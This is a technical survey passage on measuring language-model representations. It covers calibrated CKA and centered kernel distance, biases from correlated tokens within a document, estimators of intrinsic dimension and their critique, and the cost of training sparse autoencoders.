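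Chance can't easily explain the result for neighbour overlap, because the chance level with 1,024 samples is only about 0.01 and doesn't depend on width. The evidence for the negative result is weaker, because the correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 are smaller than before but not zero, and the Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs of models. All 204 pairs had significantly more global similarity than chance would produce, so the dispute is about whether that similarity grows. With only 1,024 samples, chance can account for most of the raw CKA score, which makes a small trend in the remainder difficult to measure. Repeating the test with 100,000 pairs of images and texts would lower the chance level enough that calibration would hardly matter.

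The further claim that distances between neighbours do not match across models is based on CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near zero. But when the kernel is so narrow that every sample resembles only itself, both Gram matrices are close to the identity matrix, and the score is close to 1 however the samples are paired. The test then has almost no power to detect shared distances.

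Defenders of the original hypothesis can reply that its best evidence has survived, since Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap and CKNNA, and both trends are intact. Gröger and colleagues accept part of this and describe their version as a refinement. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because identical geometry would imply identical neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. The stronger hypothesis therefore remains possible but poorly supported. The "local" neighbours here are the ten nearest of 1,024 samples, or the closest 1%, and two models could agree on those by recognising the same broad subjects.

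### Centered kernel distance

No estimator of CKA can be exactly unbiased, because CKA divides one quantity by the square root of the product of two others. If there are finitely many possible inputs, each with some probability, the expected value of any estimator based on $n$ samples is a polynomial in those probabilities. CKA is in general not a polynomial, so the two cannot be equal for every set of probabilities. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator.

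They study a distance made from the same ingredients without the division. With Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ divided by the number of units, the squared *centered kernel distance* (CKD) is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L).$$

Each term is an average over only those combinations in which no sample or unit repeats. This makes each term unbiased, so their sum is too. If all units of both layers are available and the question concerns only those layers, the sample-corrected estimator $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ from the previous section is enough for all three terms, and its running totals give the result in one pass.

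Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of the estimate when both samples and units are drawn at random:

$$\operatorname{Var} < C\left[\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac1n+\frac1{d_X}+\frac1{d_Y}.$$

The bound gets tighter as the two representations become more similar, and its rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. It also shows when more data stops helping. With two layers of 4,096 units and 4,096 independent samples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00073. Unlimited samples would reduce it only to 0.00049, because the remainder depends on the number of units. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend using about as many samples as units. Their experiments on random networks, image networks and macaque recordings fit the bound, but did not include language models.

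For language models, the constant $C$ could be a serious problem. It grows with the largest fourth moment of a unit's activation at any input. If one of 4,096 entries has the value 2,600, as in LLaMA2-7B, that moment is about 11 billion. The bound is still valid, but it is too loose to be a useful guide to the actual error.

Dropping the division also makes the distance depend on scale. If one layer is a copy of another with all activations doubled, CKA is 1, but $\mathrm{CKD}^2$ is nine times $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)$. Activations often grow from layer to layer in a residual stream, so a plot of CKD against depth would partly reflect this growth. Scaling each Gram matrix so that its HSIC with itself is 1 removes the dependence on scale, but the squared distance then becomes $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$, which brings back the ratio and its bias.

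Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is a better similarity measure in general. They criticise permutation baselines because these correct the zero point but not the error from missing units, which matters mostly for brain data. When all of a model's units are available, CKD is more useful for comparing many layers at once. The HSIC values among 32 layers form a 32 × 32 table. Replacing any negative eigenvalues with zero gives distances that fit exactly into Euclidean space, so standard clustering methods work on them directly. However, bootstrap error bars for CKD become unreliable when two representations are almost identical.

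### Pairs of tokens from the same document

The corrections so far treat rows as independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Suppose $g$ documents contribute $m$ tokens each. The activation of token $t$ in document $j$ is $x_{jt} = a_j + e_{jt}$, where $a_j$ is an offset shared by all tokens in the document. Let $V_X$ be the total variance and $\rho_X$ the share of it between documents, with the same notation for $Y$. Assume that the two layers are unrelated, so that $X$ is independent of $Y$.

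For two different tokens of the same document, the expected inner product is $\rho_X V_X$ in the first layer and $\rho_Y V_Y$ in the second. For tokens of different documents it is zero. The unbiased estimator removes only the terms in which a token meets itself, so its main sum has the expected value

$$\mathbb E\sum_{i\neq i'}K_{ii'}L_{ii'} = g\,m(m-1)\,\rho_X\rho_Y V_XV_Y .$$

In the running example, the estimator removes 20.48 million terms and leaves 41.9 billion same-document terms in the score. If both layers have the same $\rho$ and $\gamma$, dividing by the corresponding self-comparison gives a remaining baseline of roughly

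$$\frac{\rho^2\gamma}{g+\rho^2\gamma}.$$

The formula no longer contains the number of tokens per document, so longer documents do not reduce its value. If all tokens of a document had the same activation, $\rho$ would be 1 and the formula would give $\gamma/(g+\gamma)$, the baseline of *biased* CKA with documents as samples.

| Documents | $\rho = 0.2$, $\gamma = 100$ | $\rho = 0.5$, $\gamma = 100$ | $\rho = 0.2$, equal variances, $d = 4{,}096$ |
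|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

A researcher can usually ignore this with 10,000 documents, but it can account for most of the score with 20 documents of a million tokens each, even though that sample has 20 million rows.

Both layers in this calculation place tokens of the same document close together. Almost any two deep layers would share this weak similarity, and it doesn't show that the two layers arrange different documents in the same way.

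### Corrections at the level of documents

Shuffling single tokens makes the problem worse. The permutation test assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the layers are unrelated, shuffled data must look statistically the same as the original data. In the original order, pairs of tokens from the same document occupy the same positions in both Gram matrices. Shuffling tokens scatters these pairs in one matrix, so their contribution almost disappears from the shuffled scores. The observed score then exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores, and the test gives a significant result even when the layers are unrelated.

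Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples require restricted permutations, which shuffle either within groups or whole groups. For documents of equal length, shuffling whole documents pairs token $t$ of document $j$ in one layer with token $t$ of another document in the other layer. Same-document pairs in one matrix are then matched with same-document pairs in the other, in both the observed and the shuffled scores. Positions also stay aligned, so similarity that comes only from token position becomes part of the baseline. Shuffling within documents instead tests whether the layers agree about individual tokens beyond agreeing about documents.

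If documents differ in length, the researcher can keep the same number of tokens from each, or use one mean vector per document. With 10,000 mean vectors, the Gram matrix fits easily in memory and 200 shuffles are quick to compute. When the study reports the best of many layer pairs, the researcher needs to apply the same shuffle of documents to every layer of the second model.

A document-level version of CKA can leave out same-document pairs altogether. The following estimator is a derivation from the formulas above, not a tested method. After subtracting the overall mean, compute for each document

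$$M_j = \frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m} x_{jt}\,y_{jt}^{\mathsf T}.$$

The inner product of $M_j$ and $M_k$ is the average of $K_{ii'}L_{ii'}$ over all pairs with one token from document $j$ and one from document $k$. Adding these up over all pairs of different documents gives

$$N(X,Y) = \frac{1}{g(g-1)}\left[\Bigl\lVert\sum_j M_j\Bigr\rVert_F^2 - \sum_j\lVert M_j\rVert_F^2\right],$$

and the score is $N(X,Y)/\sqrt{N(X,X)\,N(Y,Y)}$. The first term in the brackets is the usual streaming total. The second requires one additional number per document, which takes about 0.05% more arithmetic for documents of 2,048 tokens. Because the mean comes from the same data, a small bias remains, about $1/g$ as large as the one removed.

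With few documents, that remainder is too large. A researcher can then draw one random token from each document, apply $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ to those $g$ independent rows, and repeat this with new draws. As with minibatches, the researcher has to average the $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ values before dividing. Sampling one token per document removes the bias from same-document pairs, but it doesn't make up for having few documents. Three documents allow only six shuffles, so no p-value can be below 1/6, and a test at the 5% level needs at least four documents.

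## Estimating how many dimensions a representation uses

A layer of width 4,096 rarely uses all its dimensions equally, and there are two ways to count those it uses. The first counts the linear directions over which the variance spreads. The second counts the coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of a possibly curved set. Points spread evenly around a circle have two dimensions by the first count, because their variance is equal along two directions, and one by the second, because the angle alone locates each point. A curve that winds evenly through all 4,096 dimensions would have 4,096 dimensions by the first count and one by the second.

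### Counting directions from the spectrum

Spectral measures start from each component's share of the variance, $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$. The participation ratio from the previous section is $\gamma = 1/\sum_i p_i^2$. It also equals $\operatorname{tr}(C)^2/\lVert C\rVert_F^2$, so a researcher can compute it from the covariance matrix $C$ without finding eigenvalues. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite earlier work in which the top $\gamma$ components typically explained 70–80% of the variance.

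Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a more general family called *matrix entropy*:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $S_\alpha$ becomes the Shannon entropy $S_1 = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. When $\alpha = 2$, it equals $\log\gamma$. The exponential of the entropy gives a number of directions. Skean and colleagues write the formula for the Gram matrix, but $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $X^{\mathsf T}X$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the covariance matrix gives the same result if the data are centred.

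The *effective rank* of Roy and Vetterli (2007) is also the exponential of an entropy, but it uses shares of the singular values, $s_i/\sum_j s_j$, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) explain in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. Singular values are square roots of the eigenvalues (up to a constant), so weak directions count for much more than they would with shares of the eigenvalues. The difference is large when one direction dominates, as in the next table, where PC1 holds 97% of the variance in a layer of width 4,096.

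| Where the other 3% lies | Participation ratio | $\exp(S_1)$ | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one direction | 1.062 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Evenly over 4,095 directions | 1.063 | 1.47 | 2,756 |

The participation ratio cannot exceed $1/0.97^2$, so it is about 1.06 however the remaining variance is spread over the other 4,095 directions. For layers with massive activations, it is informative only if recomputed without PC1, which would give 1 in the first row and 4,095 in the second. The table also shows why a paper that reports "effective rank" should give the formula. Skean and colleagues state that effective rank is at most $\exp(S_1)$, but when computed from singular values it is at least $\exp(S_1)$.

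### Distortion from too few samples

Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction. The covariance matrix of a finite sample will still have unequal eigenvalues, because some directions vary more than others by chance. The *Marchenko–Pastur law* gives their distribution for large $n$ and $d$. With $q = d/n$, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between $\lambda_- = (1-\sqrt q)^2$ and $\lambda_+ = (1+\sqrt q)^2$, and for $q \le 1$ their density is

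$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi q\lambda}.$$

| Independent samples, $d = 4{,}096$ | Non-zero eigenvalues | Participation ratio (true value 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 to 9.1 | 804 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 to 2.69 | 2,906 |
| 20.48 million | 0.97 to 1.03 | 4,095 |

With 10,000 samples, the largest eigenvalue is about 20 times the smallest even though the true variance is the same in every direction. A plot of the eigenvalues would show a smooth decline that looks like structure.

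Chun and colleagues derive a similar rule for spectra that are not flat. If both samples and units are random draws from larger populations, and $Q$ is the number of recorded units, then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac1\gamma + \frac1n + \frac1Q .$$

They assume that all rows have similar lengths and that all columns do too. The $1/Q$ term drops out if the question is only about the units in this particular layer. In that case, a layer with a true participation ratio of 1,000 would have a measured ratio of 500 with 1,000 samples and 909 with 10,000.

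Their correction leaves out self-pairs, as their CKA estimator does. For a fully recorded layer with centred activations and $a_i = \lVert x_i\rVert^2$, it comes to about

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i a_i\bigr)^2-\sum_i a_i^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2-\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

This requires only one running total besides the covariance, the sum of the $a_i^2$. On synthetic data the estimator recovered the known dimension, and on language model activations its estimate did not change with sample size. The estimator still has a small bias because it is a ratio.

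If the rows are tokens that share an offset within each document, as in the previous section's model, the right-hand side of the rule has an extra term of about $\rho^2/g$, where $g$ is the number of documents. For 20 documents of a million tokens each and $\rho = 0.2$, this term alone has the same effect as having only 500 samples, and a true participation ratio of 1,000 would be measured as 333. Leaving out all pairs from the same document would remove most of this bias.

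Noise in the rows can instead raise the estimate. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses rows that average a token's state over several contexts. The noise left after averaging adds roughly the same variance to every direction. If ten directions have variance 1 and the rest have none, adding noise with variance 0.01 to all 4,096 directions raises the participation ratio from 10 to 245. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately and compute the participation ratio from the covariance *between* the halves, where independent noise cancels.

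### Entropy across the layers of language models

Skean and colleagues computed the entropy $S_1$ over the tokens of single prompts at every layer of three models. In Pythia-410M, a standard left-to-right transformer, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. It stayed high throughout BERT, which reads text in both directions, and varied less in Mamba, which passes information along the text through a recurrent state. The drop was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. An image transformer that predicts patches one after another also showed the drop, while four other kinds of vision transformer did not.

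When each layer's activations were used as text embeddings on 32 tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average, depending on the model. One proposed explanation is that middle layers filter out irrelevant detail while keeping what matters.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the drop and proves that massive activations necessarily lower the entropy. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the drop appeared when the start token's activation became extremely large. One of Skean and colleagues' measurements fits this explanation. The outputs of attention and feed-forward steps were only mildly compressed, and the large drop appeared after these were added to the residual stream, which carries the massive activations. Low entropy in the middle of a model may therefore show mainly that one token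 is far from the others, so it isn't good evidence that ordinary tokens use few dimensions there.

The measure is also unreliable for choosing layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) looked for layers with high entropy and found peaks around layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 28 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But the first layer of the Llama model also had high entropy, so the selection rule also had to require a layer past the middle of the model.

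The pattern reverses when the rows are different. Schulte and Rügamer computed the same entropy from the last tokens of 10,000 prompts, after subtracting the mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell again later. The drop in the middle layers is probably absent because their rows contain no first tokens.

### TwoNN: the ratio of two distances

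Methods for curved sets usually start from distances to nearest neighbours. *TwoNN*, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Assume that the points lie on a set of dimension $D$ and that their density is constant out to the second neighbour. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as the $D$-th power of its radius, so the probability that the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/x$ is $x^{-D}$. For the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this means

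$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-D}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

The logarithm of $\mu$ therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/D$. Setting the observed mean equal to $1/D$ gives the estimate for $N$ points:

$$\hat D = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^N \ln\mu_i}.$$

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.08 and 1.04. Their logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198, 0.0770 and 0.0392, which add up to 0.280, so the estimated dimension is $5/0.280 \approx 18$. This estimate is very uncertain because its relative standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt N$, or 45% for five points. With 5,000 independent ratios, the error would be 1.4%.

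The density and the unit of distance cancel out of the ratio, which makes the method simple to use. But in high dimensions the ratio is very close to 1. At $D = 1{,}000$, the second neighbour is on average only 0.1% farther away than the first, so small errors in the distances matter. Exact duplicates are also a problem because they make $r_1$ zero. Duplicates are common in the embedding layer of many models, where every occurrence of the same token has the same vector.

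### Larger neighbourhoods and the choice of scale

The *maximum-likelihood estimator* of Levina and Bickel (2004) uses $k$ neighbours. Let $T_j$ be the distance to the $j$-th neighbour. Given $T_k$, the $k-1$ closer points are spread evenly through the ball, so each ratio $u = T_j/T_k$ has density $D u^{D-1}$. The log-likelihood is

$$(k-1)\ln D + (D-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_j}{T_k},$$

and it is highest at

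$$\hat D(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

This gives a separate estimate for every point $x$, which the researcher then has to average. The choice of average matters when $k$ is small. With $k = 2$, the five ratios above give local estimates of 20.5, 10.5, 50.5, 13.0 and 25.5. Their arithmetic mean is 24, while their harmonic mean is 18, which matches the TwoNN estimate.

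*GRIDE*, the generalised ratios estimator of Denti and colleagues (2022), compares more distant neighbours. It usually takes the ratio $\mu$ of the $2k$-th neighbour's distance to the $k$-th. Let $u = \mu^{-D}$, which is the volume of the ball out to the $k$-th neighbour as a share of the ball out to the $2k$-th. Then $\mu$ has density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{D}{\mu}\cdot\frac{u^{k}(1-u)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)},$$

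where $B$ is the beta function. A computer finds the $D$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With $k = 1$ the method is TwoNN, and larger values of $k$ measure the dimension at a larger scale.

The estimated dimension often depends on that scale. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional at a distance of a few centimetres, but three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness. If it is crumpled into a ball, it looks three-dimensional at large distances too. In activations, noise acts like the paper's thickness, and curvature acts like the crumpling. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, therefore varied $k$ and chose a value from a range where the estimate was stable.

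The number of samples also affects the scale, but only weakly. Distances to neighbours shrink as $n^{-1/D}$, so going from 10,000 samples to 20.48 million roughly halves them if $D$ is 10, but shortens them by only 17% if $D$ is 40.

These estimators don't need the neighbours of every token, so they avoid the hours of exact search that neighbour overlap would require. Finding exact neighbours for 10,000 randomly chosen tokens among all 20.48 million takes about four seconds. As with neighbour overlap, the search should skip tokens from the same document if the question concerns variation between texts. An approximate search can bias the estimate. If it misses the second neighbour more often than the first, the ratios become too large and the estimate too low. Missing neighbours completely at random would do no harm, because a random subset of the points follows the same distribution.

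### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found that in convolutional networks trained to classify images, the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls in later ones. Janapati and Ji call this the "hunchback" pattern and note that researchers later found similar phases in transformers for images and proteins.

Cheng and colleagues studied five language models with 32 layers of width 4,096. They ran GRIDE on the last tokens of 20-token passages, 10,000 at a time. The estimated dimensions were in the tens at most, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the estimates had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia it grew during training.

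Passages that were nearest neighbours around the peak were not close together in the input layer. Around the peak, small classifiers also began to recover syntactic and semantic properties reasonably well, and one model's activations could be used to predict another's. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak marks the first full linguistic abstraction of the input. They also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, although five models are few for such a comparison. Repeating part of the study with 128 tokens gave similar results, but that is still very short compared with current context windows.

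Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, used all three estimators on 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. The hump was clearest in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and more gradual in the residual stream. For most models, the peak was close to the first layer whose output, when projected onto the vocabulary, gave a confident answer. They interpreted the peak as a sign that the model is settling on a decision.

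These two readings do not necessarily conflict, but the pattern itself depends on the choice of rows and measure:

| One row per | Measure | Change with depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token of one prompt | Entropy | Falls in the middle layers, then rises (Pythia) | Skean and colleagues |
| Token of one prompt | GRIDE | Peaks in early to middle layers | Viswanathan and colleagues |
| Last token of a prompt | GRIDE | Rises, then falls | Cheng and colleagues |
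| Last token of a prompt | Entropy | Rises, then falls | Schulte and Rügamer |

One massive token could produce the results in both of the first two rows, even though they seem to contradict each other. It can dominate the covariance of 1,024 tokens while affecting hardly any of their 1,024 distance ratios.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, found a different pattern, in which the estimates fell with depth, often to below ten. Their rows were the states of the newest token at successive steps of generating an answer. These states depend strongly on one another, so the estimates may partly reflect how smoothly the state moves from step to step.

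### Schulte and Rügamer's objection

Schulte and Rügamer accept that the rise and fall is real. They argue that it cannot be a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension.

They first tested accuracy by drawing 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension and running TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on them. Both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension grew, and using more neighbours did not fix this. The errors arise because both estimators assume that density is constant in the neighbourhood of each point. In a ball of dimension 100, a region expected to contain one of 5,000 points has 92% of the radius of the whole ball, so a point's neighbourhood extends well past the edge of the data. Bringing neighbours within a tenth of the ball's radius takes roughly $10^D$ points in $D$ dimensions, so even 20 million tokens are enough for only about seven dimensions.

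Researchers often respond that the estimates are lower bounds and that comparisons between layers remain valid. Schulte and Rügamer answer with a theorem. They define dimension by how the probability of landing in a small ball depends on its radius:

$$D(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(\text{ball of radius } r \text{ around } x)}{\log r}.$$

On a smooth $D$-dimensional set the probability is proportional to $r^D$, so the limit is $D$. All three estimators aim at this quantity. Now let $f$ be a *Lipschitz* map, one that stretches distances by at most some factor $L$. Every point within $r/L$ of $x$ ends up within $r$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $r$ around $f(x)$ therefore has at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r/L$ around $x$, which is proportional to $(r/L)^D$. After taking logarithms and dividing by $\log r$, which is negative for small $r$, the dimension at $f(x)$ is at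 most

$$\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{D\,(\log r-\log L)}{\log r} = D.$$

Linear layers, convolutions, standard activation functions, pooling and normalisation are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. The true dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next. The estimates do rise, so they do not track the true dimension even in relative terms. The theorem also covers data on several separate surfaces, such as one per image class, and estimates for single ImageNet classes also rose.

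The last part of the argument applies only to language models and shows that, under the definition above, every layer of every language model has dimension zero. A vocabulary is finite, so the set of all finite prompts is countable. Each layer maps these prompts to a countable set of activations, and a countable set has dimension zero. In terms of the definition, any prompt that can occur has some probability $c > 0$. A ball of radius $r$ around its activation has at least that probability, however small $r$ is, and $\log c/\log r$ goes to zero as $r$ does. This proof does not need the Lipschitz condition.

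### Does the argument hold for attention?

Standard attention is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs, as Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge, but Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) proved in *On the Regularity of Attention* that it is Lipschitz on bounded sets. In a trained model, the inputs to attention are bounded in practice, because the model has finitely many token embeddings and usually normalises activations before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, show that the stretching factor for a sequence of $T$ tokens grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, and that a bound independent of $T$ applies to very long sequences. The Lipschitz condition therefore holds at any fixed context length.

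Models that send each token to a few selected subnetworks are not continuous, since a tiny change in input can switch the selection. This discontinuity doesn't justify the estimates either, because there are only finitely many possible selections. If the model is Lipschitz within each selection, the union of the resulting pieces has no higher dimension than the highest-dimensional piece.

The theorem does not rule out the rise that Cheng and colleagues found, because it limits the dimension of a layer's output by the dimension of its *whole input*. In a convolutional network, one row contains the entire layer, so the theorem applies directly. But in a language model, a last-token state depends on the states of all earlier tokens as well as the last-token state one layer below. If 20 token states each varied along one coordinate, independently of the others, the last token's state could vary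 along 20 coordinates after one attention step, even though the layer is Lipschitz.

For language models, the objection therefore rests on countability. The argument is correct, but it concerns distances that no experiment measures. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible passages of 20 tokens, and a sample of ten thousand cannot show the spacing between all the others. Countability also applies to digital images, whose pixels have finitely many values. Schulte and Rügamer treat images differently because the light they record varies continuously, whereas there is no natural path from one word to another. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns which idealisation suits the data rather than the recorded numbers.

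In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) instead idealises a model's states as lying *on* a smooth surface of low dimension. The two idealisations are compatible, just as whole numbers have dimension zero but lie on a line. Mabrok estimated that six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters used 1–3% of their width. However, many surfaces of different dimensions pass through any finite set of points, so the states alone do not determine which surface is right.

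### Estimates at a finite scale

A finite-scale estimate can change while the true dimension stays the same. For example, a ribbon 1 unit long and 0.001 wide looks like a line at distances of 0.01. A linear map that stretches its width 1,000 times turns it into a square, which looks two-dimensional at the same distances. The map is Lipschitz, and the true dimension is 2 before and after. The estimate is still right to rise, because a negligible direction has become important.

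Such estimates can also be useful in practice. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of a prompt's tokens correlates with how hard the text is for the model to predict. They then trained a linear classifier on each prompt's estimates at all layers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. It was 90–95% accurate and outperformed two widely used safety filters on the same data. This result does not depend on the estimates having anything to do with intrinsic dimension. *IdEst* (2026) uses an estimate based on the shortest network connecting all points to assess the quality of representations without labels.

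The evidence for other uses of these estimates is weaker. Janapati and Ji found lower dimension estimates for fine-tuned models than for models given examples in the prompt, while Doimo and colleagues (2024) had generally found the opposite. Ma and colleagues report that lower dimension alone does not reliably predict better reasoning.

The objection rules out reading an estimate of 20 as "this layer needs 20 coordinates". It also weakens explanations that depend on a literal surface expanding and contracting. Cheng and colleagues' evidence that the model's processing changes around the peak does not depend on reading the estimates literally.

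### What drives the patterns

Schulte and Rügamer looked for another cause in the last-token states of their three language models. Width is 4,096 at every layer, so it could not explain the rise. The average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed with depth, staying at about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia.

In early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1 and raised the dimension estimates. In later layers, the far distances grew slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimates fell. Activations also got longer with depth, closely matching the pattern in neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model moves last-token states into different regions as it adds the context of each prompt.

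Growth in activation length cannot fully explain the changes in the estimate. If neighbours lie at distances 10 and 11, doubling every activation moves them to 20 and 22, which leaves the ratio at 1.1. The estimate rises only if the growth is uneven, for example if the distances become 20 and 21. In the convolutional networks, activation lengths tended to fall with depth, yet the estimates rose and fell.

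They therefore favour the spread of variance over linear directions as the explanation. Entropy and estimated dimension followed very similar curves in the language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. If they are right, nearest-neighbour estimates of a layer's dimension mostly repeat information already in the covariance matrix.

The evidence for this is that the curves look alike, without an experiment that changes one and observes the other. A direct test would be to run the same estimator on normally distributed random vectors with the same covariance as each layer, since these have no clusters or curved structure. If their estimates rose and fell in the same way and reached the same height, the spread of variance would be enough to explain the pattern. Any difference would measure what the neighbour distances add. The test needs only the streaming totals and a few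 seconds of computation per layer.

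## Learning feature dictionaries from token sequences

PCA can find at most 4,096 directions in a layer of width 4,096, all mutually orthogonal. Language models handle far more than 4,096 topics, names and grammatical patterns, but each token involves only a few. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features have nearly orthogonal directions and only a few are active at once. Researchers call this *superposition*.

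Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/64, and the closest pair among 131,072 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.1. If 64 features with such directions are active with strength 1, their combined effect along the direction of an inactive feature is typically $\sqrt{64}/64 = 0.125$, so active and inactive features remain easy to distinguish. If all 131,072 were active, the effect would be about 5.7, much larger than the strength of any single feature. A sparse autoencoder is trained to recover these directions from activations alone, so its dictionary needs more entries than the activations have dimensions.

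### The autoencoder and its sparsity rules

For an activation $x$ of width $d$ and a dictionary of $F$ features, the SAE computes

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a provisional value $a_j$ for each feature, and the rule $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the active columns. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ while keeping $z$ sparse.

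| Rule | Values that stay | How training enforces sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive values | Penalty on the sum of the values |
| TopK | The $K$ largest for each token | Exactly $K$ per token |
| BatchTopK | The $KB$ largest in a batch of $B$ tokens | $K$ per token on average |
| JumpReLU | Values above a threshold learned for each feature | Penalty on the number of active features |

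BatchTopK lets complicated tokens use more features than simple ones, but which features a token activates then depends on the rest of its batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) therefore replaces BatchTopK after training with a fixed threshold estimated during training. The activation function is then a JumpReLU with one threshold for all features.

Massive activations can also distort BatchTopK's selection. With $K = 20$ and 2,048 tokens per batch, it keeps the 40,960 largest feature values across the batch. A token whose activation has 1,000 times the norm of the others could account for thousands of these, a large share of the total. Luo and colleagues remove the start-of-sequence position before training.

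### Cost and training at scale

An SAE with width 4,096 and 131,072 features has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \approx 1.07$ billion weights in its encoder and decoder. SAEs for all 32 layers of the running example would have 34 billion weights in total, over four times as many as the language model. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages, so training one SAE at 32 bits takes 17 GB of memory, not counting activations.

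The encoder needs 537 million multiplications per token. With 64 active features, the decoder needs only 262,000, but ordinary (dense) matrix code multiplies all the zeros too. A *sparse kernel* is a GPU routine that skips the zeros. Training with dense code takes five full-size products per token. With TopK, a sparse kernel can skip nearly all the work in four of them. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a billion tokens would take 3.7 hours with dense code and about 45 minutes with sparse kernels. Running an 8-billion-parameter model up to its middle layer to produce the activations takes another 5.6 hours.

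The number of tokens required depends mostly on rare features. A feature that is active on one token in ten million would appear about twice in the 20.48 million tokens of the running example, and 100 times in a billion. A billion activations take up 8.2 TB at 16 bits, so training programs often keep a buffer of perhaps a million, draw random batches from it and refill it as the language model processes more text. Random draws matter because tokens from the same document are correlated. At $\rho = 0.05$, a batch of 4,096 consecutive tokens from two documents has an effective sample size of about 40. A batch of the same size drawn at random from a buffer of 488 documents has an effective sample size of about 2,900.

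Some features become inactive early in training. Under TopK, an inactive feature gets no gradient, so it may never recover. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an auxiliary loss that trains unused features to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. Luo and colleagues used this loss with a weight of 1/32, but 8–9% of their BatchTopK features were never active on test data.

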